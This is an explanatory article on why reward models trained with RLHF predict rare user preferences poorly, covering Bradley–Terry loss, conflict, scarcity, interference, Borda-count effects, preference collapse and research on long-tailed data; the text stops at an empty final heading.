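# How reward model accuracy falls for rare preferences in the training population

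## What does a reward model learn, and what makes a preference rare?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how much people would prefer that response. Developers train it on a record of human choices between responses, then use its scores to train a language model or to choose among a language model's answers. This method is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People's preferences differ, and some appear in the record far more often than others. The scores may predict common preferences well and rare ones badly.

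RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of a useful answer, and from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. That leaves RLHF largely with style and other qualities that are hard to quantify and on which sensible people can differ.

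### From choices to scores

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking gave between six and 36 pairs. Other projects show two responses at a time and ask how strongly the person prefers one of them, on a scale of five or eight points. But Lambert notes that developers usually discard the strength and keep only which response was preferred, so a mild preference and a strong one produce the same label.

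To build the reward model, developers typically take an existing language model and add a small layer that outputs a single score, r. They connect scores to choices through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The training objective, the Bradley–Terry loss, penalises the model for each pair according to how improbable it made the person's actual choice:

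loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The loss is 0.31 for a margin of +1, 0.69 for a margin of 0 and 1.31 for a margin of −1. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all the pairs.

The formula has no term for the person who chose. A standard reward model of this kind is therefore user-blind. It takes only the prompt and the response as input, so it gives the same response to the same prompt the same score for every user. A user-conditioned reward model also takes information about the person, such as an identifier, a profile or a few past choices.

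Developers use the reward model's scores in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to favour higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In rejection sampling, which is simpler, the language model writes perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and developers train the language model on the top-ranked ones. Best-of-N sampling skips this training and gives the user the highest-scoring of N responses. A user-blind reward model ranks those responses the same way for every user, so a user who prefers a lower-ranked response does not get it.

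### Reward accuracy, and what disagreement does to it

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its reward accuracy, which is the share of held-out preference pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Suppose a model scores three pairs, with the preferred response first, as 2.1 against 0.4, 0.3 against 0.2, and −0.5 against 1.0. It is right on the first two, so its accuracy is 67%. The size of the margin doesn't matter, so the second pair counts as much as the first. Random guessing would average 50%.

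A good reward model can in principle reach 100% accuracy when one response contains a bug or a factual error, but usually not when the choice is a matter of taste. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, puts the ceiling on some older human-labelled test sets at 60% to 70% because the annotators disagree with each other. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training set with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labelers held out of training with 69.6%. The models therefore matched the labelers about as often as the labelers matched each other, which is consistent with such a ceiling. That is a decent result for the group, but it doesn't show whether the errors were spread evenly across labelers or concentrated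 on a few.

Disagreement of this sort combines noise with steady differences in what people want. Noise arises when annotators are tired, or when two responses are so alike that the same person might choose differently tomorrow. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, reported significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task similarly and were trying to rate consistently. Carelessness therefore cannot explain all of the disagreement, but close calls might explain a good part of the rest. A rare preference, as meant here, has to be consistent: the person would make the same kind of choice again. A single label per pair cannot show whether a disagreement is noise or a steady difference, and many datasets have only one. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons, for example, were labelled by only one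 contractor each, for cost reasons.

Developers then usually discard what evidence there was. When several people have labelled the same pair, developers commonly merge their labels by majority vote or into a combined ranking, according to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025). If each pair has one label, developers can pool the pairs without recording who labelled them. Imagine 100 people comparing the same two responses, 85 of whom choose A. A majority vote leaves one label, for A, and discards the 15 choices for B. Pooling keeps all 100 labels, but the 15 count as contradictions of the 85 when training a user-blind model, and the loss is lowest when the model scores A higher.

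*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a review of 95 papers, criticised this practice of aggregating away disagreement and recommended attaching a pseudonymous annotator identifier to every item of feedback. Without one, nobody can check whether the same few people's preferences were repeatedly overridden.

### Four things that "minority" can mean

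"Minority" can refer to a small number of people, a small number of labels, a demographic group or an unusual subject, and any of these can occur without the others.

A preference is rare by head count when few people hold it, which depends on the population rather than the preference itself. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) simulates 500 users and assigns them preference types using DSP, a dataset in which each prompt has responses in several styles. Academic style went to 60% of the users and business style to 25%. Literary style, entertainment style and the plain response with no role-play went to 5% each, so wanting an ordinary answer is a rare preference in that population.

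The number of people who hold a preference is separate from the number of labels that reflect it. Every user in the simulation has 20 samples, so the few who hold a rare preference each have as much data as any other user. In real datasets, a few people can supply much of the data. Kirk and colleagues point out that 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback in one Anthropic dataset, and that five people supplied half of it for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions using the web. Those five each contributed a tenth of all labels on average, so one of them could have a preference that no one else shares and still strongly affect the data.

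Demographic minorities are groups defined by attributes such as ethnicity, religion or age. Membership may well correlate with particular preferences, but it doesn't have to, and Zhao and colleagues stress that the rarity of a person's preferences is not necessarily tied to any demographic attribute. Rare preferences also differ from unusual topics. Requests to extract information from a text made up only 1.9% of the prompts in the InstructGPT comparison data, against 45.6% for open-ended generation. A reward model might be weak on extraction because it was trained on few examples, even if everyone agreed about which extraction was better.

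In a pool where nearly everyone rewards length, an annotator who likes two-sentence answers has a preference that is rare by head count. It is rare even if she belongs to the pool's largest demographic group, labels more pairs than any colleague and works on everyday writing requests. A colleague who picks the accurate answer each time has an extremely common preference, even if he comes from a small religious community and labels only a handful of tasks on an unusual topic, such as extraction.

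### Measuring support

The support rate measures how common a person's preferences are in the training population. Zhao and colleagues use two versions of it.

For DSP, which sorts people into types, the support rate is the share of the population with the same type. Someone who prefers literary answers, for example, has a support rate of 5%. The other version, which needs no types, takes each choice a person made, finds the fraction of the other people who would have chosen the same way, and averages those fractions. Suppose a person made two choices and there are three other people. If all three agree with the first choice and one agrees with the second, the support rate is four out of six, or 67%. Zhao and colleagues apply this version to Personal-LLM, a dataset whose simulated users are weighted mixtures of existing reward models.

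Type share and average agreement are close only when everyone outside a type opposes it on every pair. Otherwise agreement is higher than type share, sometimes far higher. Suppose 5% of people prefer British spelling, spelling decides one pair in ten, and everyone agrees about the other nine. Type share is 5%, but average agreement with a British speller is about 90%, so a user-blind model could serve these people well nearly all the time.

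Types can also have equal shares of the population but different agreement rates. Dong and colleagues treated eight reward models as the eight users of a Personal-LLM population, so each user made up one eighth of it. They measured how often each user sided with the majority vote, which is closely related to the agreement rate, and found values from 33% to 93%.

Studies also differ in where they draw the line between the majority and minority groups. Dong and colleagues put users in the minority if they agree with the majority vote less than half the time. By that rule, none of the five busiest annotators of TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, is in the minority, since their agreement rates ranged from 81% to 87%. On Personal-LLM, Zhao and colleagues define the minority as the 15% of users with the lowest support rates, which produces a minority group in any population, however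 much its users agree. Minority accuracies from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

### How an average conceals the problem

Suppose 85% of users belong to the majority group and 15% to the minority group, and the two groups choose differently on 30% of pairs (the contested pairs). A user-blind model picks the majority's choice 90% of the time, on contested and uncontested pairs alike. On contested pairs, it therefore picks the minority's choice only 10% of the time. Its accuracy for the minority over all pairs is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%.

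| | Majority group (85%) | Minority group (15%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontested pairs (70%) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Contested pairs (30%) | 90% | 10% | 78% |
| All pairs | 90% | 66% | 86.4% |

Reporting only the overall accuracy of 86.4% can make the model seem to work for nearly everyone. Even the 66% accuracy for minority users overstates how well the model predicts their distinct preferences, because it comes mostly from pairs on which both groups agree. On the pairs where they disagree, the model does far worse than chance for the minority. If the minority shrinks to 5% of users, overall accuracy rises to 88.8%, although accuracy for the minority is still 66%. If the test labels come from a majority vote, they no longer reflect the minority's choices, and the reported accuracy is 90%.

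Improving the model in the ordinary way does not remove the gap. A user-blind model that matched the majority on every pair would score 95.5% on average but 70% for the minority.

The 30% in this example is plausible. Dong and colleagues found that at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority on 16% of pairs in Personal-LLM and 27% in TL;DR. In P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset built around opposing preferences, the figure was 98%.

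Actual results can look much like the table. On Personal-LLM, a standard Bradley–Terry model trained by Zhao and colleagues scored 83.2% overall, 87.9% for the majority group and 56.7% for the minority group. But not all results follow this pattern. *P-GenRM* (2026) introduces a user-conditioned reward model and evaluates it on PRISM, a dataset of individual people's feedback on language models. The users in PRISM form a few large clusters and many small ones. Accuracy was 65.32% over all samples and 65.21% when every cluster counted equally, so the overall average obscured very little in this case.

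## Why would training favour common preferences?

Training could favour common preferences for three reasons. A user-blind model has to give the same answer to people who want different things, and its loss is lowest when that answer suits the larger group (conflict). A user-conditioned model can give different answers, but it has fewer examples of rare preferences to learn from (scarcity). It also uses the same parameters for everyone, so training on common preferences can make its predictions for other people less accurate (interference). More data would help with scarcity but not with conflict.

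### Conflict

Take a contested pair on which a share π of people choose response A and the rest choose B. Write m for the margin r(A) − r(B). The average Bradley–Terry loss on this pair is

L(m) = −π log σ(m) − (1 − π) log σ(−m)

The slope of this curve is σ(m) − π, so the loss reaches its minimum where σ(m) = π, which means

m = ln(π / (1 − π))

At π = 0.85, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.73. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point for whole datasets: the loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals the annotators' choice frequency on every pair.

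The margin m settles where the upward and downward pushes from the labels balance. Each choice of A pushes the margin up with a force of 1 − σ(m), and each choice of B pushes it down with a force of σ(m). At a margin of 1.73, the 85 labels for A push up with 0.15 each and the 15 labels for B push down with 0.85 each, which totals 12.75 in each direction. Each minority label therefore pushes more than five times as hard as a majority label, but there are too few of them to make the margin negative.

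The resulting margin is a good estimate of how opinion divides, but the ranking depends only on its sign, so the model ranks the pair correctly for every majority user and wrongly for every minority user. More labels make this worse, if anything. A model that follows whichever response got more labels will pick the minority's preferred response 15% of the time with one label from a random person, 6% of the time with three labels, and almost never with 25. Conflict should therefore push accuracy for the minority below 50% on contested pairs, and close to zero for a well-trained model.

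The fitted margin would be the same if all 100 people were undecided and each picked A with 85% probability. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each response has a single true value, every annotator judges it with some personal bias, and the difference between the biases on a pair is a fresh random draw each time. Under these assumptions, the 15 people who chose B did so by chance and are no more likely than anyone else to choose a response like B in later comparisons. A rare preference violates the assumption of fresh random draws because the people who hold it choose consistently.

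Conflict also requires that the input doesn't show who is choosing, or by what standard. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information hidden context. They trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The original labels produced little conflict, because the prompts in the two halves differed so much that a model could infer which standard applied. So they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

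They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response 3.7% of the time, but one trained on both harmlessness and helpfulness labels did so 25.1% of the time. The combined model was also worse at judging helpfulness than a model trained on helpfulness alone (68.2% accuracy against 72.6%). Neither standard was rare here, so this is evidence that conflict between standards can lower accuracy without an imbalance in numbers.

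### Borda count

When there are only two responses, the reward model gives the higher score to the one most people prefer. When there are more, it still gives each response a single score, which it uses in every comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rate of wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs, and a model that can give each response any score.

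At the minimum of the loss, a response's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, must equal its actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the scores must rank responses by their actual win rates.

That order can differ from the order by average utility, where utility means how much a response is worth to a person. In an example from the same paper, everyone always picks the response with the higher utility:

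| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 60% | 65% | 25% |

Sixty percent of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. A's win rate averages 60% and B's averages (40% + 90%) / 2 = 65%, so B ranks first even though most people prefer A to B. (The paper also counts each response against itself as half a win, which changes the average win rates of A, B and C to 57%, 60% and 33% but not their order.) Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these choices puts B about 0.15 above A, so the model predicts that 46% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do.

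On the pair of A and B, the model ranks the majority's choice lower, but it would rank that choice higher if C were not in the dataset. A user-blind model tends to favour common preferences, but the result on a particular pair can depend on which other responses people compared. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) checked how often this might matter, using estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. When they varied how often each option appeared in comparisons, the Borda ranking changed for 306 of the questions, and the top option changed for 136.

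Sometimes training favours a compromise that nobody much likes. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. A single model trained on their anonymous comparisons learned to serve lukewarm coffee.

Borda count also gives little weight to strong preferences. Shirali and colleagues imagine a response that 90% of people like slightly more than the alternative (a reward of 1 against 0.5) and 10% find offensive (−10 against 0.5). The average reward is −0.1 for the offensive response and 0.5 for the alternative. But if people choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, 56% of the labels favour the offensive response, so the reward model scores it higher.

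Whether average utility is the right target is open to dispute. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that, under a mild technical condition, the two rankings agree when individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Ordinary noise may well meet these assumptions, but a consistent preference for short answers doesn't, because it raises the utility of all the short responses together.

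### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

In general, no algorithm can recover a ranking of responses by average utility from the same labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with two populations. In the first, half the people prefer response B to response A by 3 points and the other half prefer A by 1. In the second, half prefer B by 1 point and the other half prefer A by 3. If people always choose the response they prefer, the labels split 50–50 in both populations, but average utility is higher for B in the first and for A in the second.

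Real people choose less consistently when they care less, so choice frequencies do carry some information about how strongly they feel. Proposition 5.1 of Shirali and colleagues shows that this information isn't enough to learn the ranking of responses by average reward. The proposition assumes that there are at least two responses and two types of user, that a user's chance of choosing a response varies continuously with the difference in reward, and that each label comes from a random user with no identifying information. Under these conditions, no algorithm can learn the ranking, even though learning here only means beating random guessing by some fixed amount for every possible set of rewards. The number of labels the algorithm uses may depend on the average rewards but not on how individuals vary around them.

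The simplest of their three proofs works by dilution. It starts with a population whose average favours A over B, adds indifferent people until the original members are only one in 1,000, and multiplies the original members' rewards by 1,000. The average reward of each response is unchanged, so the algorithm must still favour A with the same number of labels, even though 999 labels in 1,000 are now coin flips. Further dilution brings the data arbitrarily close to pure coin flips, and the algorithm must still pick A more than half the time. The same argument, starting from a population whose average favours B, requires the algorithm to pick B more than half the time from the same coin flips, so it can't meet both requirements.

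The problem doesn't depend on the extreme preferences that make the proof easy. Suppose a tenth of people choose A over B 99% of the time and the rest choose A 44.6% of the time. The labels split 50–50, but under the Bradley–Terry formula the average reward is about 0.26 higher for A than for B. If A and B are swapped, the labels still split 50–50, but the average reward is higher for B.

The result leaves a good deal open:

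- Labels that share an annotator carry extra information. Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which two labels came from the same person is enough to estimate how much rewards vary between people, and so to correct the usual training objective approximately.
- Labels from every type of user on every pair are enough to learn the average ranking, if people follow the Bradley–Terry formula. When all types agree on a pair, the chance that they agree on A is σ of their summed reward differences, which reveals the average. The method discards every pair on which the types disagree.
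- Extra assumptions about the population may help. Dumoulin and colleagues managed to separate their two coffee drinkers without identifiers, though the same approach failed in a larger experiment with language models.

It is also a worst-case result. Shirali and colleagues trained reward models for three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test cases, compared with 93.9% for the model trained on labels that all three types agreed on. The target throughout is a single ranking for everyone, so even a model that learned it perfectly would be wrong for anyone whose preference differs from the average.

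### Scarcity

Giving the model the user's identity removes the conflict in principle, and with enough data the model could be accurate for every user. But it may not have enough data from users with rare preferences. In the simulated DSP population of Zhao and colleagues, for example, the 5% of users who prefer literary style supply only a twelfth as many pairs as the 60% who prefer academic style.

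Statistical error often shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a twelfth of the data means an error √12, or about 3.5, times as large. The effect on accuracy depends on how large the errors are compared with the true margin. Suppose the true margin is 1 and the model's estimates for academic users scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimate has the right sign 98% of the time. For literary users, the standard deviation is 1.73, and the estimate has the right sign only 72% of the time. As the data shrinks further, the errors grow relative to the true margin and accuracy falls towards 50%. Scarcity by itself doesn't take accuracy below 50%, because errors with no systematic direction are as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it.

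3.5 is probably at the high end for reward models, which have very sparse data even for common preferences. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public leaderboard on which people had compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per chatbot. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so the model has to generalise from similar responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text.

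For a neural network trained on embeddings with d dimensions, their bound on the error in the margin shrinks roughly as

n^(−s / (2(s + d)))

where n is the number of pairs and s is larger when the true reward function is smoother. The exponent is always smaller than one half. If s equals d, a twelfth of the data makes the bound only about 1.9 times as large, and with more dimensions the ratio approaches 1. This narrows the gap between the groups for an unwelcome reason, which is that extra data does little for the large group either. It is also a bound on the error rather than a measurement of it, so real models could do better.

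### Interference

Scarce data would affect a rare group even if it had its own model. But in practice groups share one model, and each training step moves the shared parameters in a direction averaged over all the data. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the gap they find in user-conditioned models to this. They argue that common preferences supply more frequent and more consistent gradients, the signals that determine which way training adjusts each parameter.

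A toy model shows how training could favour common preferences. Suppose that 85% of users prefer formal answers, 15% prefer casual ones, and the reward model receives each user's group as an input. It computes the margin for the formal answer as w + v, where w is a parameter shared by everyone and v is specific to the user's group. All parameters start at zero, so every label has a gradient of magnitude 0.5. Leaving out the learning rate, which scales every update equally, the majority's labels raise w by 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 in the first step and the minority's lower it by 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, for a net rise of 0.35. The minority's v falls by only 0.075. The minority's margin is then 0.35 − 0.075 = +0.275, which favours formal answers even though this group prefers casual ones.

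The problem corrects itself if training goes on long enough. As the model fits the majority's labels, they affect its updates less, and the minority's labels start to dominate. When the updates are followed step by step, the minority's margin keeps moving in the wrong direction until the model gives the majority's choices about 80% probability, and it reaches the right sign only at about 90%. The remaining interference therefore depends on when training stops, and reward models are often trained briefly. Siththaranjan and colleagues, for instance, made a single pass through their combined data. A model with too little capacity to represent both preferences could keep the error however long it trained.

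If the same toy model trained only on the minority's data, its margin would have the right sign from the first step. So if interference is the cause of low minority accuracy, training a separate model on the same minority data should raise it. If scarcity is the cause, separate training should not help, because the amount of data is the same.

### Telling the causes apart

The separate-training test only works if it starts from a user-conditioned model. For a user-blind model, removing the majority's data also removes the conflict, so a gain wouldn't show which change caused it. Separate training also means that a model trained only on a small group has to learn everything from that group's data, including what most groups agree on, such as that a correct answer beats a wrong one. In overall accuracy, a loss on these uncontested pairs could easily cancel out a gain on contested ones.

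The causes can also combine. If a user-conditioned model has too little data to connect a person's profile with their preferences, it may predict what most people choose. Its accuracy on contested pairs then falls below 50%, like that of a user-blind model, even though the original cause was a shortage of data. Below-chance accuracy is therefore good evidence that majority preferences are shaping the predictions, but not that the model lacks information about the user.

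Even with a user-blind model, minority accuracy depends on how often the minority disagrees with the majority, so a single figure is hard to interpret on its own. On DSP, the standard Bradley–Terry model of Zhao and colleagues scored 78.76% for the majority group and 31.47% for the minority group. Scarcity alone cannot explain a score that far below 50%, but disagreement between the groups could. If the model picks the majority's choice 78.76% of the time on every kind of pair, the groups would have to disagree on about 82% of the minority's pairs to give 31.47%. That seems plausible for a dataset built from deliberately different styles.

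The 56.67% accuracy for minority users on Personal-LLM is harder to interpret. By the same arithmetic, 41% of pairs would have to be contested to produce it. But severe scarcity would also produce a score just above 50%, and only the accuracy on contested pairs could distinguish the two explanations.

### Preference collapse

Rare preferences can also disappear when the reward model is used to train the language model (the policy), even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term preference collapse for cases where the trained policy virtually disregards minority preferences.

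Suppose 51% of people prefer A and the reward model has the right margin, 0.04. A language model trained only to maximise reward will still give A every time, because A always scores slightly higher. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model (the reference model), the best policy satisfies

P(A) / P(B) = [P_ref(A) / P_ref(B)] × e^(m / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1 and the margin derived earlier, the last factor is simply π / (1 − π). If the reference model is equally likely to give either response, the policy reproduces the division of opinion, giving A 51% of the time.

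Reference models rarely give two responses equally often. If the reference model gives A 99 times as often as B, and 40% of people prefer B, the policy gives B only 0.7% of the time. If 60% prefer B, the policy still gives it only 1.5% of the time. Because the policy keeps the reference model's bias, this kind of collapse can wipe out a majority preference too.

Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of responses from two small language models and found that the reference probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in length partly explain this, since a longer response usually has a far lower total probability. They changed the penalty to one that favours varied output, without changing the reward model. This reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

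## What does research on long-tailed data say about learning rare cases?

Scarcity is a problem in many kinds of data besides preferences. A collection of bird photographs contains a few common species in ordinary poses and many unusual combinations, and many facts appear on only a handful of web pages. Such data has a long tail, meaning that many kinds of case each appear only a few times but together make up a large share of the whole. Research on long tails measures how much scarcity hurts performance and how far larger models or more data reduce that loss. Its findings apply only partly to preferences, because common data can contradict a rare preference but usually contains nothing about a rare fact.

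### Why a learner has to memorise

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as one bird species photographed from one angle. All members of a subpopulation share the same correct label, and a learner often can't predict that label until it has seen an example. Memorisation has an exact definition here:

memorisation = P(correct on an example | it is in the training data) − P(correct on it | it is left out)

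The difficult examples are those that are the only ones of their kind in the training data. Memorising such an example helps if others from its subpopulation will appear later and has almost no effect if they won't, but a learner can't tell which is the case from a single example.

The loss in accuracy is easy to calculate in one of Feldman's cases. Half of all cases come from 500 uncommon subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in 1,000. The other half come from 500,000 much rarer ones, each with a frequency of one in a million. Each subpopulation has one of two possible labels, and a learner can find out which only by seeing an example from it. The learner sees 1,000 training examples.

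- On average, 184 of the uncommon subpopulations and about 500 of the oddities appear exactly once.
- The 184 subpopulations make up 18.4% of future cases. The 500 oddities make up 0.05%.
- A learner that memorises all 684 labels gets those future cases right. One that memorises none of them has to guess and gets half of them wrong, which adds 9.2 percentage points of error.
- The best possible learner still has an error of 34.2%, because it has to guess on everything it has never seen. Refusing to memorise single examples raises this to 43.4%.

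Nearly three quarters of the memorised labels are useless, but the learner can't discard them without also discarding the useful ones. Feldman proves more generally that each time a learner fails to fit the only example from a subpopulation, its expected error rises by τ₁, the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. Here τ₁ is about 0.27/n, where n is the number of training examples. For a standard long-tailed distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, it is about 0.47/n. The added error is negligible if no subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, because the single examples are then almost all oddities.

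Limits on memorisation, such as strong regularisation or model compression, can hurt small groups most. Feldman compares two groups with equally varied data, one with 50,000 examples and the other with 10,000. Capping memorisation at 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and about 3.5 for the smaller group.

### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data, then gave each image a memorisation score by comparing the networks that had seen it with those that hadn't. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered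 it by 2.6.

That difference is modest, but the theory also predicts that individual memorised images help with particular test images that resemble them. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 888 test images that depended strongly on memorised training images, 774 of them on just one. Without those training images, accuracy on the 888 fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. This accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy, from 76.06% to 73.52%. Some of the matches were near-duplicate photographs, which exaggerate the benefit, but most were only similar.

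*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) then tested the theory on language tasks. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites both image and language experiments as support, but warns that memorisation may reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

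### Rare facts in language models

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy on trivia questions depends on the number of training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of the open model BLOOM-176B rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of these documents rose from 10 to 10,000.

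On a second set of questions, people who could read the background text did best on those with the fewest relevant documents, so rare questions weren't simply harder. The researchers also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions from the training data and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy dropped significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents themselves had made the model more accurate.

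Accuracy on rare facts also rose with the logarithm of model size. Extrapolating from this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times its actual number, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, though their introduction gives 10^15. The estimate assumes that only size changes, so it is a poor guide to what current models know. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that scaling has improved average performance but that failures on infrequent knowledge persist.

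Retrieval was more promising than increasing model size. When Kandpal and colleagues used a keyword search to choose three Wikipedia paragraphs and added them to the prompt, accuracy improved most on rare questions. For preferences, the nearest equivalent of such a paragraph is a record of the user's past choices.

### When a larger network does worse

Making a network larger can reduce its accuracy on a rare group. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which networks learned to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which few of the blond people are men. The training examples were weighted so that every group counted equally. As the networks grew, average error fell, but the highest error for any group rose from 25.6% to more than 60%.

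Their explanation is that a large network can fit all its training data in several ways, and training favours the one that requires the least memorisation. Suppose gender predicts the label for 900 of 1,000 photographs, while visible hair colour predicts it for only 800 because some pictures are unclear. Relying on gender leaves 100 photographs to memorise, compared with 200 for hair colour. A large network therefore relies on gender and memorises the blond men it has seen, which doesn't help it recognise new ones. A small network can't memorise these exceptions, which carry extra weight, so it does better by relying on hair colour.

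In simulations, the harm disappeared when the groups were the same size or when the researchers removed the misleading feature. Discarding majority examples until the groups were balanced also worked. A large network trained on only 3.4% of the CelebA data had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found no such harm in ordinary training without group weights. Larger pre-trained networks did better on the worst group in two of four tasks and about the same in the other two. Networks trained from scratch neither improved nor got worse with size. These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that unweighted networks did badly on the worst group at every size. Reward models usually start from a pre-trained language model and use an unweighted loss, so the results of Pham and colleagues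 probably apply better to them.

Popularity is a likely counterpart to this shortcut in user-conditioned reward models. If predicting the most popular choice fits 85% of the training pairs, a large model could memorise the other 15% without learning how a user's profile relates to their preferences. It would then fit the minority users' training pairs perfectly but still predict the majority's choices for those users on new pairs.

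### Would more data help?

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to find out whether a group needs more data or something else. They split each group's error into three parts:

- **Noise** is the error that would remain even for the best possible predictor.
- **Bias** is the error that arises when the model's typical prediction, over many possible training sets, differs from the best one.
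- **Variance** is the effect of having trained on one particular sample.

More data reduces variance. A more flexible model can reduce bias, and only additional information about each case can reduce noise. To estimate how much more data would achieve, Chen and colleagues train on samples of increasing size and fit a learning curve to each group's error:

error = α n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the number of examples n grows, and δ is the floor. Suppose a group's error is 35% with 400 examples, 20% with 1,600 and 12.5% with 6,400. These figures fit a floor of 5%, so more data is worth collecting. If the errors at the same sample sizes were 35%, 33.5% and 32.75%, the floor would be 32% and more data would barely reduce the error.

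More data can shrink one gap in a model's errors between groups while leaving another unchanged. Chen and colleagues used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Their model missed high earners more often among women than among men, and this gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The gap was 6 percentage points with the full training set, and extrapolating the fitted curves gave about 4 points with unlimited data. The model also wrongly classified men as high earners more often than it did women. That gap was about 8 points, and the extrapolation showed no change with more data.

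A small group doesn't always have the highest error. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care, the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, even though white patients made up 70.8%. In preliminary tests, training a separate classifier for each group raised the error for every group, so the benefit of learning from other groups' data evidently outweighed any interference.

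For rare preferences, more training data can increase a reward model's error. Suppose 85% of people choose A over B. If the model can't tell users apart, extra labels only make it more likely to pick A, which is wrong for the minority. Its bias for the minority is 100%, and variance reduces the error because the model picks B only when its training sample is unrepresentative. Chen and colleagues' formula accounts for this by subtracting variance wherever the typical prediction is wrong.

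The minority's learning curve on contested pairs is therefore a useful test. If error falls towards zero as the data grows, the main problem was scarcity. If error rises or settles above 50%, majority preferences are determining the predictions.

### Where the analogy fails

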